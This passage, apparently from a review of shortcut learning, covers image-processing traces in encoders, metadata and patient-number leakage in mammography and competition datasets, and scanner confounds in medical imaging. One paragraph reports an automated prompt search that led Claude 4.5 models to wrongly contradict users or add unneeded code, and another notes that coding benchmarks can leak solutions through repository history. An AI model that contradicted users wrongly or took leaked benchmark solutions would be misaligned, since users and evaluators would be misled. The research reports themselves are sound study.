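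Cameras also affected image search. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of each pair to search for the other. An encoder could succeed almost every time when the wrong answers came from a different type of camera than the search picture, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

Ramos and colleagues could not establish the cause. They suspected a lack of augmentation (random changes to training images), and adding augmentation did reduce the traces in an encoder they trained themselves. But SigLIP, a family of caption-trained encoders, retained less of this information without heavy augmentation, according to the supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*.

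### Tracing the cause to the training data

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict what an image shows. They measured the association between JPEG settings and object classes with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Across four network designs, encoders trained on ImageNet-21k retained more information about processing and cameras than those trained on ImageNet-1k, and that information interfered more with object recognition. This comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in size and the training procedures were not identical.

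Stojnić and colleagues then created the correlation themselves. They combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing color to make 22 JPEG settings, and randomly assigned one to each class in ImageNet-1k. Each image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, so Cramér's V was roughly equal to p. Because 1,000 classes shared 22 settings, a setting could narrow the choice to about 45 classes but could not identify one.

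The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet50, at several levels of p. When p was zero, a probe could identify the compression setting only slightly better than chance, and its accuracy rose with p. As in the two-cue calculation, high levels of p made the network worse at recognizing objects in ordinary test images but better on test images that preserved the artifact because they were compressed according to the same scheme as the training data.

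The correlation with compression also made the network retain more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, none of which the researchers had manipulated. The network had apparently learned to use fine pixel detail in general. Assigning 13 levels of resizing instead of JPEG settings gave similar results, as did repeating the compression experiment with two vision transformers, a different type of network. At low p, however, each class appears under many settings, which may itself train a network to ignore compression. The design cannot separate that effect from the effect of the weaker correlation.

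Image topics correlate naturally with camera settings in Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of web images with captions. About 40 million of the images include camera information. Stojnić and colleagues grouped the captions of these images into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that photographers used longer lenses for football than for plots of land. They selected three sets of 6.4 million images each. One set, a random sample, had a Cramér's V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings, and the other two had values of 0.396 and 0.166.

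Encoders trained on the set with the strongest correlation were the most easily misled by the type of camera. Those trained on the set with the weakest correlation tended to be the least affected and were the best at recognizing objects. The probes showed no such clear pattern.

### Encoding a trace and relying on it

A network encodes a trace if a probe can recover it from the embedding. It relies on the trace if changing only the trace changes the network's predictions. Stojnić and colleagues measured both for a ResNet50 trained on unmodified ImageNet-1k, which encoded much more about compression than it used. A probe identified the JPEG setting 37.3% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, but accuracy differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the same-label and opposite-label tests.

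Differences between the network's layers suggest how this happens. In every version that Stojnić and colleagues examined, the first two of five blocks of layers were enough for a probe to recover the JPEG setting well. The information then faded in the deeper blocks of the network trained on ordinary data, but continued to grow in the network trained with a strong correlation. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found differences between layers, with shallow layers mostly adding information about the shortcut and deep layers mostly losing information about the content.

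A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Showing reliance requires a test that changes the trace.

### Is the learner at fault?

In the two-cue example, it seems wrong to blame a classifier that makes the best possible predictions. The argument that the specification failed, and not the learner, has four premises:

1. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training labels, and the builders judge the result on held-out data from the same collection.
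2. In that collection, a rule that uses an artifact scores at least as well as any rule that uses only content.
3. Nothing in the images, labels or metric excludes the artifact.
4. A learner does its job if it returns a rule with the best available score.

A learner can work correctly and still return a rule that uses an artifact. If the artifact improves the score, the learner has to use it, and the fault lies in the specification.

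The argument holds for the 99% artifact, because a learner that ignored it would score 19 percentage points lower on the builders' own test. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that memorizing examples is rational, and "not a failure of the learner", when there are too few of them to justify a more structured rule.

### The learner's own biases

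The second premise is false for some of the experiments already described. In the banded data of Shah and colleagues, a rule using the complex features could have given 100% accuracy, but training found one that gave 95%. The same is true of the larger but less predictive shortcuts that Hermann and colleagues studied. The cause in these cases is the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency toward some rules over others.

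The builders also choose the network and the training method, but counting these as part of the specification would make every failure a failure of specification. It is more useful to compare the model's score with what a rule based on content would have scored on the same test. If the content rule would have scored higher, the learner failed. If it would have scored lower, the specification failed. If the two would have tied, the specification left the choice open and the learner's bias determined which rule the model learned, which is the situation D'Amour and colleagues describe.

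Many pipeline artifacts predict the label well enough to make this a problem of specification. In one mammography collection, for example, image sizes perfectly separated the classes. The natural correlation between compression and class in ImageNet is much weaker, but some use of compression may still be justified, because the best classifier adjusts its confidence even for a weak cue.

The bias can also be weaker than the early experiments suggested. Shah and colleagues made composite pictures that paired handwritten zeros with photographs of cars, and ones with photographs of trucks. Four standard networks used only the digits, although one could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited this task with a method that treats the strongest components in a spectral analysis of a network as its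 most important features. It found networks that did respond to the photographs.

### Larger models

Larger models can learn more complicated rules, but that cannot make them prefer content over the 99% artifact, since even a perfect learner would follow the artifact. Where the artifact is less predictive, the evidence is mixed. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help in Shah and colleagues' experiments, and depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. However, both groups used small networks and artificial data for these comparisons.

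Murray and colleagues tested much larger models with a program that searches for prompts that trigger a behavior in the wrong context. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, since superseded, 52% of the final prompts made Haiku, the smallest model, wrongly contradict the user, compared with 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus, the largest. For unnecessary computer code, the shares were 28%, 15% and 32%. The larger models were clearly better at avoiding wrongful contradiction, but not at avoiding unnecessary code.

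Giving a model more time to reason has mixed effects as well. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested how well language models predict students' grades without examples. With longer reasoning, some models, including Claude Opus 4, became less accurate. The analysis showed attention shifting from hours of study to less relevant facts such as sleep and stress. Qwen3-32B, however, became more accurate.

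*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) makes the best case for larger models. Once a model has fully learned a shortcut, the many examples that fit it contribute little to further training, so the few that contradict it have more influence. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. But it only helps if the content predicts the label better than the artifact does. In the two-cue example, content alone is right for 8 images in 1,000 and the artifact alone for 198, so switching to the content would lower accuracy.

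More capable models may do better when the task is specified more fully. Of the agents Bao and colleagues tested, only those built on current models reliably avoided using leaky variables when given the time of prediction, so the improvement required both a better model and a fuller specification.

### More data

More data from the same pipeline will not remove a strong artifact. If the collection grows from 1,000 images to 10,000, there will be 1,980 images for which only the artifact predicts the correct label and 80 for which only the content does, so the artifact's advantage just becomes easier to measure.

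When the artifact is weaker than the content, more data can help. Marty and colleagues explain this by treating learning as compression. The cost of a rule p is

cost = L(p) + N × (average bits per label),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and N is the number of examples. The average is the number of bits needed to record each label for someone who already has the rule's prediction. A more accurate rule leaves less to record. An ideal learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost.

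Encoding each label takes 0.72 bits with the 80% content cue and 0.88 bits with the 70% artifact. Suppose the content rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, because shadows in lungs are more complicated than scanner texture. It saves 0.16 bits per label, so the rule and labels together take fewer bits than with the artifact only after about 6,300 examples. With fewer examples, the ideal learner uses the artifact even though it is less predictive. The 99% artifact takes only 0.08 bits per label, so if it is also simpler than the content rule, it takes fewer total bits at any N.

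The same formula implies that more data can do harm. An artifact may be very predictive but complicated, such as a large set of marks that each identify a source. A learner will ignore it while data are scarce and use it once there are enough examples for the better predictions to outweigh the extra length of describing it.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to judge whether handwritten digits were smaller or larger than five. When the shortcut was the digit's color, more data moved the networks from color to shape. When the shortcut was a watermark drawn from a large bank of patterns, more data eventually moved them from shape to the watermark. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the images were simple, the researchers designed the artifacts, and the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate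 set of features. Real networks switch gradually and can use several features at once.

Data from more varied sources can also help by weakening the correlation itself. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts that a learner will then need fewer examples to switch from a simple shortcut to the content. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on three equally large sets of web images, and those trained on the set with the weakest correlation between topic and camera recognized objects best.

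## Storage artifacts in file headers, identifiers and record order

A stored medical image comes with a file name, a folder, a header, a width and height, a patient number and a place in a list. Some records also contain traces of later editing. None of this depicts the patient's body, but it can predict the diagnosis if people filed the records of healthy and sick patients differently.

These properties reach a model by two routes. The direct route, common with tables, is that the stored property is itself an input. A patient number, for example, is a column like any other, and the model can use it unless someone removes it. On the indirect route, the model receives only pixels, but the property has left a trace in them. Suppose someone shrinks two mammograms to 224 by 224 pixels, one from 2816 by 3584 and the other from 467 by 578. Each new pixel replaces about 200 pixels of the larger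 image but only about five of the smaller one, so the two still differ in texture.

Image encoders can retain traces of how an image was resized. Ramos and colleagues used probes to recover the amount of resizing. They also tested whether a probe could identify which of four interpolation methods (formulas for calculating the new pixels) they had used. This was the hardest of their processing tests, but with the best encoders, the probes' accuracy was still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

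Removing a direct signal from the data can leave an indirect one. In *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020), researchers trained a network to recognize cropped photographs. Cropping makes a photograph smaller, so they resized every photograph, cropped or not, to a random width between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels. After that, the width alone could not reveal whether a photograph had been cropped. But a cropped photograph has fewer original pixels to fill the same width, so resizing can still give it a different texture.

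### Image sizes in KAU-BCMD

The mammography collection whose image sizes gave away the class is KAU-BCMD, from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Toufah and colleagues discovered the problem while preparing to compare quantum and classical models on breast images. The label is the name of the folder that holds an image, and it gives the radiologist's rating on a scale called BI-RADS. Category 1 means that the radiologist found nothing, and categories 4 and 5 mean that cancer is suspected. These are the image sizes in the researchers' local copy:

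| Category | Images | Width × height in pixels (number of images) |
|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS 1 | 1,865 | 2816 × 3584 (1,552), 1284 × 577 (237), 824 × 578 (76) |
| BI-RADS 4 | 102 | 467 × 578 (98), 482 × 578 (4) |
| BI-RADS 5 | 24 | 24 different sizes, one for each image |

The two classes have no image sizes in common, so a classifier given only each image's width, height, megapixel count and aspect ratio reached an AUC of 1.0000. A single cutoff on width would have separated the classes, because every suspicious image is narrower than every normal one.

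In a public copy from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, the normal images have the same sizes, but the BI-RADS 4 images are exactly 800 pixels wider. The classifier's mean AUC there was 0.979 over 20 random splits that kept each patient's images together. Four images account for the whole difference. They are 1,282 pixels wide and all belong to one patient, so the training data had no images of that width when the classifier ranked them. The nearest widths in training were 1,267 for suspicious images and 1,284 for normal ones, and the classifier put the four with the normal images. They are 4 of the 126 suspicious images, so ranking them wrongly can lower the AUC by at most 4/126, or about 0.032. Looking up each exact size in a table would still separate the classes perfectly.

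Image size most likely differs between the classes because someone exported or cropped them separately, although Toufah and colleagues did not see how the files were made. Differences between patients, such as breast size, do not seem to explain it. Both classes contain views of the whole breast, and of the 21 patients in the public copy with images in both classes, none has a normal image and a suspicious image of the same size.

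An image model could also use the difference, since the four measures of texture and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847 on the public copy after resizing. Toufah and colleagues expected that every model in their comparison, quantum or classical, would have scored close to 1.0 without these checks. They did not measure how much a trained network would rely on the traces.

### Patient numbers in CMMD

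All 5,202 images in the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) measure 2294 by 1914 pixels, so a classifier that receives only the dimensions performs at chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.5. The labels are also better, because they come from biopsies. However, a classifier can recover the diagnosis from the patient numbers, which look like "D1-0001".

The prefix shows whether a patient belongs to part D1 or part D2 of the database. In D1, 563 of 1,107 breasts have a malignant finding (50.9%), and in D2, 753 of 765 do (98.4%). The database's creators described both parts openly. They compiled D2 from patients with known molecular subtypes of breast cancer, so nearly everyone in it has cancer.

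The prefix alone predicts malignancy with an AUC of 0.7753. D2 contains 57.2% of the malignant breasts and 2.2% of the benign ones. For a binary predictor, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.5 + (0.572 − 0.022)/2 = 0.775. Pooling the two parts without accounting for the prefix makes this signal available to any model that can tell them apart.

Toufah and colleagues noticed the division only because their texture measures reached an AUC of 0.6275 on the pooled images, just above the limit of 0.60 they had set in advance. They then restricted the database to D1, where the AUC fell to 0.581 and the data passed. Later they added a check that used only the serial number after the prefix, and it reached an AUC of 0.9926 on the 331 test breasts.

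The reason is visible when the serial numbers in D1 are divided into ten equal groups, from lowest to highest:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 54% | 36% | 89% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% | 98% |

The database lists patients with the same diagnosis in long runs, so a held-out patient's number usually falls between those of training patients from the same run, and the classifier only has to learn where each run begins and ends. Based on the figures in the table, predicting cancer from a patient's group would give an AUC of about 0.94. Assuming that cancer becomes more likely as patient numbers rise would give only about 0.64, so a check for a steady trend would miss most of the problem.

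A model that receives only pixels cannot use a serial number, so the AUC of 0.9926 is no evidence that image models trained on D1 relied on a shortcut. Record order could still affect these models if the images also changed along the list, for example because a hospital replaced a machine partway through, but Toufah and colleagues did not test for that. Their four simple texture measures scored low, which suggests that any such change is not obvious, although a network might detect one that those measures miss.

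Record order can still cause problems outside the model. Using the last fifth of D1 as a test set without shuffling would make about 99% of the test cases malignant. A file name or patient number can also be included in a table of inputs by accident. Toufah and colleagues found the same leakage in another of their own benchmarks and had to withdraw the part that used D1.

### CBIS-DDSM and the collections that passed

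The evidence is weaker for CBIS-DDSM, a widely used collection of digitized film mammograms. Its 2,853 images have 2,448 distinct sizes, 122 of which occur in both the malignant and the benign class. Over 20 random splits, image dimensions predicted malignancy with average AUCs of 0.688 for patients with calcifications, 0.635 for patients with masses and 0.654 for the two groups combined. All three exceed the limit of 0.60. On the collection's official splits, the AUCs were 0.563, 0.588 and 0.618, so only the combined value exceeds the limit.

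Toufah and colleagues fixed the limit and the use of 20 splits beforehand, but decided to judge by the average only after seeing the results. Using the average is reasonable because the official calcification test had only 37 images in their copy, but a choice made that late cannot support a firm verdict of failure. Both methods suggest a modest association between size and diagnosis. In digitized film cropped to the breast, part of this association may come from the breast itself, in which case size is not a purely non-content signal.

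The two groups have separate official splits, and combining them puts 31 patients in both the training set and the test set. Serial numbers are close to uninformative in CBIS-DDSM, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.54.

Three other collections passed, but they faced few checks:

| Collection | Checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| M-SYNTH (simulated images) | Simple whole-image measures; metadata | 0.507; 0.500 |
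| INbreast | Image dimensions | 0.486 |
| VinDr-Mammo (59.8% of the images) | Image dimensions | 0.573 |

D1 passed two checks before failing a third, so passing one or two checks is weak evidence that a collection is sound. VinDr-Mammo would have failed if the limit had been 0.55.

All the researchers work for Qanary, a company that develops mammography software, and two of them have applied for a patent on checking input data. That gives them an interest in finding such faults, but the main results are easy to check. Readers can check the CMMD results with only the public label file and the KAU-BCMD result with only the image sizes in the Kaggle copy.

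### Patient identifiers in KDD Cup 2008

Competitors had found informative patient numbers in breast cancer data 18 years earlier. For KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, Siemens provided data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in their mammograms and described each spot with 117 numerical features. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, describe how their team won both of the competition's tasks, partly by plotting the cases against the patient numbers. The numbers fell into groups with very different rates of cancer:

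| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the competition's test data. In one task, entrants had to rank the suspicious spots, and the number helped only a little. Adding the patient's group to a simple model raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 in the team's own tests, out of a maximum of 0.1. The number helped much more in the other task, where entrants had to list as many healthy patients as possible and a single patient with cancer disqualified the list. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the number, and at around 1,100 with it. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients.

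Merging sources can easily produce patient numbers that predict a diagnosis. One clinic may number its patients from 1, while another uses seven-digit numbers from a regional system. If someone joins the two files and keeps the numbers, each number reveals its source. If one clinic screens healthy women and the other treats cancer, the source predicts the diagnosis. Perlich and colleagues suspected something of this kind. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more cancer cases.

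Identifiers can still leak information after names are removed for privacy. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) point out in *Medical Data Mining* that when a system replaces a real identifier with a generated one, the new number may carry information about when and where it was created. The Boston X-ray collection avoids this by using random numbers.

Deleting the patient number would not have fixed the competition either. Perlich and colleagues tested whether the 117 image features could reveal a patient's group, using only spots without cancer so that the groups' different cancer rates could not affect the result. A simple model identified the lowest-numbered group with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest-numbered group with an AUC of 0.75. Entrants who never looked at the patient numbers therefore probably still benefited from them, because the image features partly revealed the group.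 Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the reported results were likely to be inflated, though they did not measure by how much.

Whether a model may use such a group depends on how patients came to be in it. Rosset and colleagues argue that the patient number is leakage if patients were put in a group because they had cancer, which seems to have happened here. If the groups were regions with different cancer rates, a model for use across those regions could legitimately use the difference, though it would be better to give the model the region than a range of patient numbers.

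### Traces of deleted information

Editing a record can also leave a signal. The same team won a 2008 contest to identify hospital patients with pneumonia, held by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, so a patient whose only diagnosis was pneumonia had a record marked as medical but containing no diagnosis. In the test data, every such record was a case of pneumonia. Coding benchmarks have a related weakness when a repository's stored history still contains the solution.

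Rosset and colleagues estimate that the traces of deletion alone gave an AUC of 0.84, more than the runner-up's 0.83. A model could also exploit these traces without its builders knowing. A standard model scored 0.80 with the number of diagnosis codes as a numeric input, which meant its risk estimate could only rise or fall steadily with that number. With each count as a separate category, the model could give zero a special weight, and its score rose to 0.88. Rosset and colleagues suggest that such a large jump after a small change should make researchers suspicious.

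### Duplicate files in brain-tumor collections

Merging collections can also put copies of the same image in both the training and test sets. Much of the research on recognizing brain tumors in MRI scans relies on a few collections from Kaggle. The largest that Vangala and colleagues audited, known as Nickparvar after its compiler, combines three older collections, including SARTAJ. Researchers sometimes train a model on Nickparvar and present SARTAJ as an independent test set.

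To find copies, Vangala and colleagues shrank every scan to 64 by 64 pixels and counted two scans as near-copies if their pixels correlated at 0.98 or higher. In Nickparvar, 28.8% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. In SARTAJ, 65.7% did, and 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte identical to a training image. Nickparvar also contained 82.9% of SARTAJ, so most of the supposedly independent test consists of images from the same collection as the training data. The method found no copies in a chest X-ray collection used for comparison. A common alternative, which compares short codes computed from each image, wrongly flagged 93% of that collection's test images.

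Vangala and colleagues trained nine types of network on Nickparvar and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Removing the 460 duplicated test images raised it by only 0.009 on average, and the best network stayed at 0.950. The copies may have been no easier than the other images, or the training may have been too short for the networks to memorize individual scans. The networks may also have scored well without memorizing, because the classes came from different sources. A classifier that received only file properties, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, distinguished tumor from no tumor with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for a trained ResNet-50.

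In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) found a larger effect in the current release of the same collection. By a somewhat different criterion, 35.6% of the test images had near-copies in the training folder, and ten pairs of near-copies had different diagnoses. Asare removed these test images along with any from patients known to be in the training folder, which left 773 of 1,600. The accuracy of six models fell from 94.5–95.6% to 90.3–91.7%. About 67 of the most accurate model's 71 errors on the full test set were on the 773 remaining images.

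The other 827 images may have been easier, so the gap in scores doesn't by itself show that the models had memorized them. Nearly all the test images from one source, Figshare, came from patients who were also in the training folder, so Asare's filter removed almost all of them. The six models got at least 98% of the Figshare images right, compared with 80% to 85% of those from SARTAJ. The scores also use different measures. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same on the full test set, which has 400 images of each class. Removing images unevenly can lower plain accuracy by leaving a larger share of a difficult class. Most of the errors were on gliomas, one of the three tumor types.

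Asare also shows that an image's source correlates with its diagnosis. Of the 400 test images without a tumor, 391 came from one source, Br35H, and none from Figshare. Removing duplicates does not change this, so a network can still gain from recognizing the source. The six models' accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other on the original test set, but ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on 1,675 images from a separate collection, after Asare had removed copies of the training data.

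## Acquisition artifacts from scanners, hospitals and cameras

Scanners, technicians and laboratories leave marks in the pixels of medical images. A model may still recognize the machine behind each image from these marks when the collection has random patient numbers, a single image size and no duplicates. The marks help predict a diagnosis when hospitals use different equipment for patients with different diseases, or when researchers take their sick and healthy patients from different places.

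### How triage ties a machine to a disease

For a chest X-ray, a patient who can walk to the radiology department usually stands facing the detector, and the beam enters through the back. If the patient is too ill to move, a technician wheels a portable machine to the bed, puts the detector behind the patient's back and takes the picture from the front. The heart looks larger in this view, the shoulders sit differently in the frame, and the technician uses whatever left-right marker the ward keeps. A doctor's judgment of how ill the patient is therefore affects the image before anyone examines the lungs.

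At Mount Sinai, about 80% of the chest X-rays with a recorded machine type were portable. The emergency department's portable images had black and white inverted and contained distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. These traces help explain how Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish the emergency department's images from the wards' without error.

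However, a trace that a network detects easily may not help much in predicting disease. Even perfect recognition of the department would add little for pneumonia. About 94% of the pneumonia cases in these portable images came from the wards, but so did 92% of the images without pneumonia, because the wards took most of the X-rays. Ranking patients by department would give an AUC of only 0.5 + (0.94 − 0.92)/2 = 0.51, compared with 0.861 for ranking them by hospital.

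Medical images can also show signs of treatment. Patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) often have a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than a subtle collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube and then miss the pneumothorax in emergency patients who have not yet had a tube inserted. Doctors everywhere use chest tubes, so such a model might score well at other hospitals and still be of little use.

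### Changing the pneumonia rates at two hospitals

Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and Indiana. One of their networks identified the source of more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal tokens that mark left and right were especially informative, but hiding them would not have concealed the source. The network analyzed each image as a grid of 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

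To test whether a pneumonia model would exploit such differences, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, equal for men and women, and the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The table's column for hospital alone shows the AUC implied by each hospital's pneumonia rate for a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital.

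| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Model, both hospitals | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the rates became more unequal, its score on the two hospitals' combined test set rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is stronger evidence than the original model's drop, because the researchers controlled the difference in rates themselves. It is less certain that unequal rates made the model worse in Indiana, because the few pneumonia cases there make its scores imprecise. For the most unequal group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

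Models trained at a single hospital also lost accuracy elsewhere. A model trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and one trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither could have learned to tell the two hospitals apart. Differences between scanners within a hospital may have contributed to the drop, and so may differences in labeling. The program that labeled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the NIH's, so even a model that examined only the lungs could score lower at the other hospital.

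### Hip fractures in matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for the same problem within one health system. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 779 of which showed a fracture. They used the images to predict fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the examination. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for distinguishing the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the scanner manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

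Details of how the hospital handled each case, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures better than the images did. A model given only the handling details known when the image was taken, without the image itself, scored 0.89. Adding the image did not improve the score.

The researchers then tested how much of the image model's 0.78 came from the fracture. They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and chose a similar number of images without a fracture, first at random and then by matching their patients to the fracture patients on more and more variables. Like testing within age groups, this matching removes the advantage of relying on the matched variables.

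| How the images without a fracture were chosen | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar body mass index, pain and recent falls as well | 0.67 |
| Similar scanner, department and other hospital variables as well | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex would have missed the problem almost entirely. Matching on symptoms also equalized the odds of a fracture on the two most-used scanners, so part of the drop to 0.67 may already be due to the equipment. Badgeley and colleagues think hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different machines.

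The model was a weak fracture detector. Its training set had only 572 images with a fracture, and the researchers shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase a fine crack. They used a network trained on everyday photographs without adapting it to X-rays, and condensed its description of each image to ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. This procedure may have kept information about the scanner while losing information about the fracture, so the result doesn't show that a better network would behave the same way.

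For comparison, Badgeley and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to the predictions of a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from emergency patients in Adelaide, Australia. The AUC was 0.99 both with randomly chosen images and after full matching. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so some unrecorded difference between the groups may have remained. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole score, because at Mount Sinai, where the links between fractures and hospital routine were stronger, all the hospital variables together reached an AUC of only 0.89.

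Badgeley and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data and the design. The Adelaide model had twice as many training images as the Mount Sinai model, and 12% of them had a fracture compared with 3%, so it had about eight times as many fractures to learn from. People had checked some of its labels by hand. A separate network first found the hip joint and cropped the image to it, which removed any markers near the edge. The fracture model then received the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Although the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most, it shows that a network can detect fractures without much help from the recorded variables, at least where the training images make the fracture visible.

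If a model uses the patient's age or the scanner, a doctor may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the patient's details alone and 0.86 for a model trained on both the image and the details. In this simulation, an image model that relied on confounders still helped, and double counting lowered the AUC relatively little.

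### Swapping markers on COVID-19 X-rays

In the pneumonia and fracture studies, ordinary medical care had linked the equipment to the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups accidentally created a stronger link by building detectors from two collections, one containing only patients with COVID-19 and the other only patients without it. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly.

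DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their COVID-19 images came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington Allen School, 2021).

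Choosing more similar sources did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Valencia images, where one research team had published both the positive and negative collections and all the cases came from the same region. These networks, too, did well on held-out images and poorly on outside ones. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods, so a network could still distinguish them by origin.

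The evidence did not support two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models' performance dropped just as much, so the cause was unlikely to be a network with enough capacity to learn irrelevant details. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This made it unlikely that the drop occurred because the published images showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose original labels came from laboratory tests.

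To see what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the left-right markers and the image edges. The researchers then tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

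For comparison, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that a marker or a patient's position can change a prediction this much, but not that it usually does.

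The networks did detect some real signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones. It changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The researchers concluded that real signs accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. Even the half of that performance that carried over to new hospitals may include shortcuts, because networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the beam there.

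### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

A COVID-19 detector can use both real signs of disease and artifacts, so its score is hard to interpret. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health avoided this problem by testing for traits that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research program, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. ResNet18, a small standard network, predicted which patients avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63 and which avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73.

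A clinic's location could produce such a result. If people in one city eat more refried beans than people in another, and clinics in the two cities use different X-ray machines, the type of machine will correlate with diet. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* lists equipment and clinical site markers among the confounders. It adds that attempts to remove them were only marginally successful, because the models then used other patterns. The models could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

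Some of the signal may have come from the body. On average, men and women differ in knee size and in how much beer they drink, so a network could have predicted beer drinking partly by recognizing a patient's sex. It would then have learned something real from the image, but nothing about beer itself. The score for beans is also modest.

The predictions therefore show that an AUC clearly above 0.5 is poor evidence of a biological link between an image and a trait, but not that a model for arthritis relies on the same patterns. In Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers say that being able to learn a variable "merely establishes potential".

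### The submitting hospital on a tissue slide

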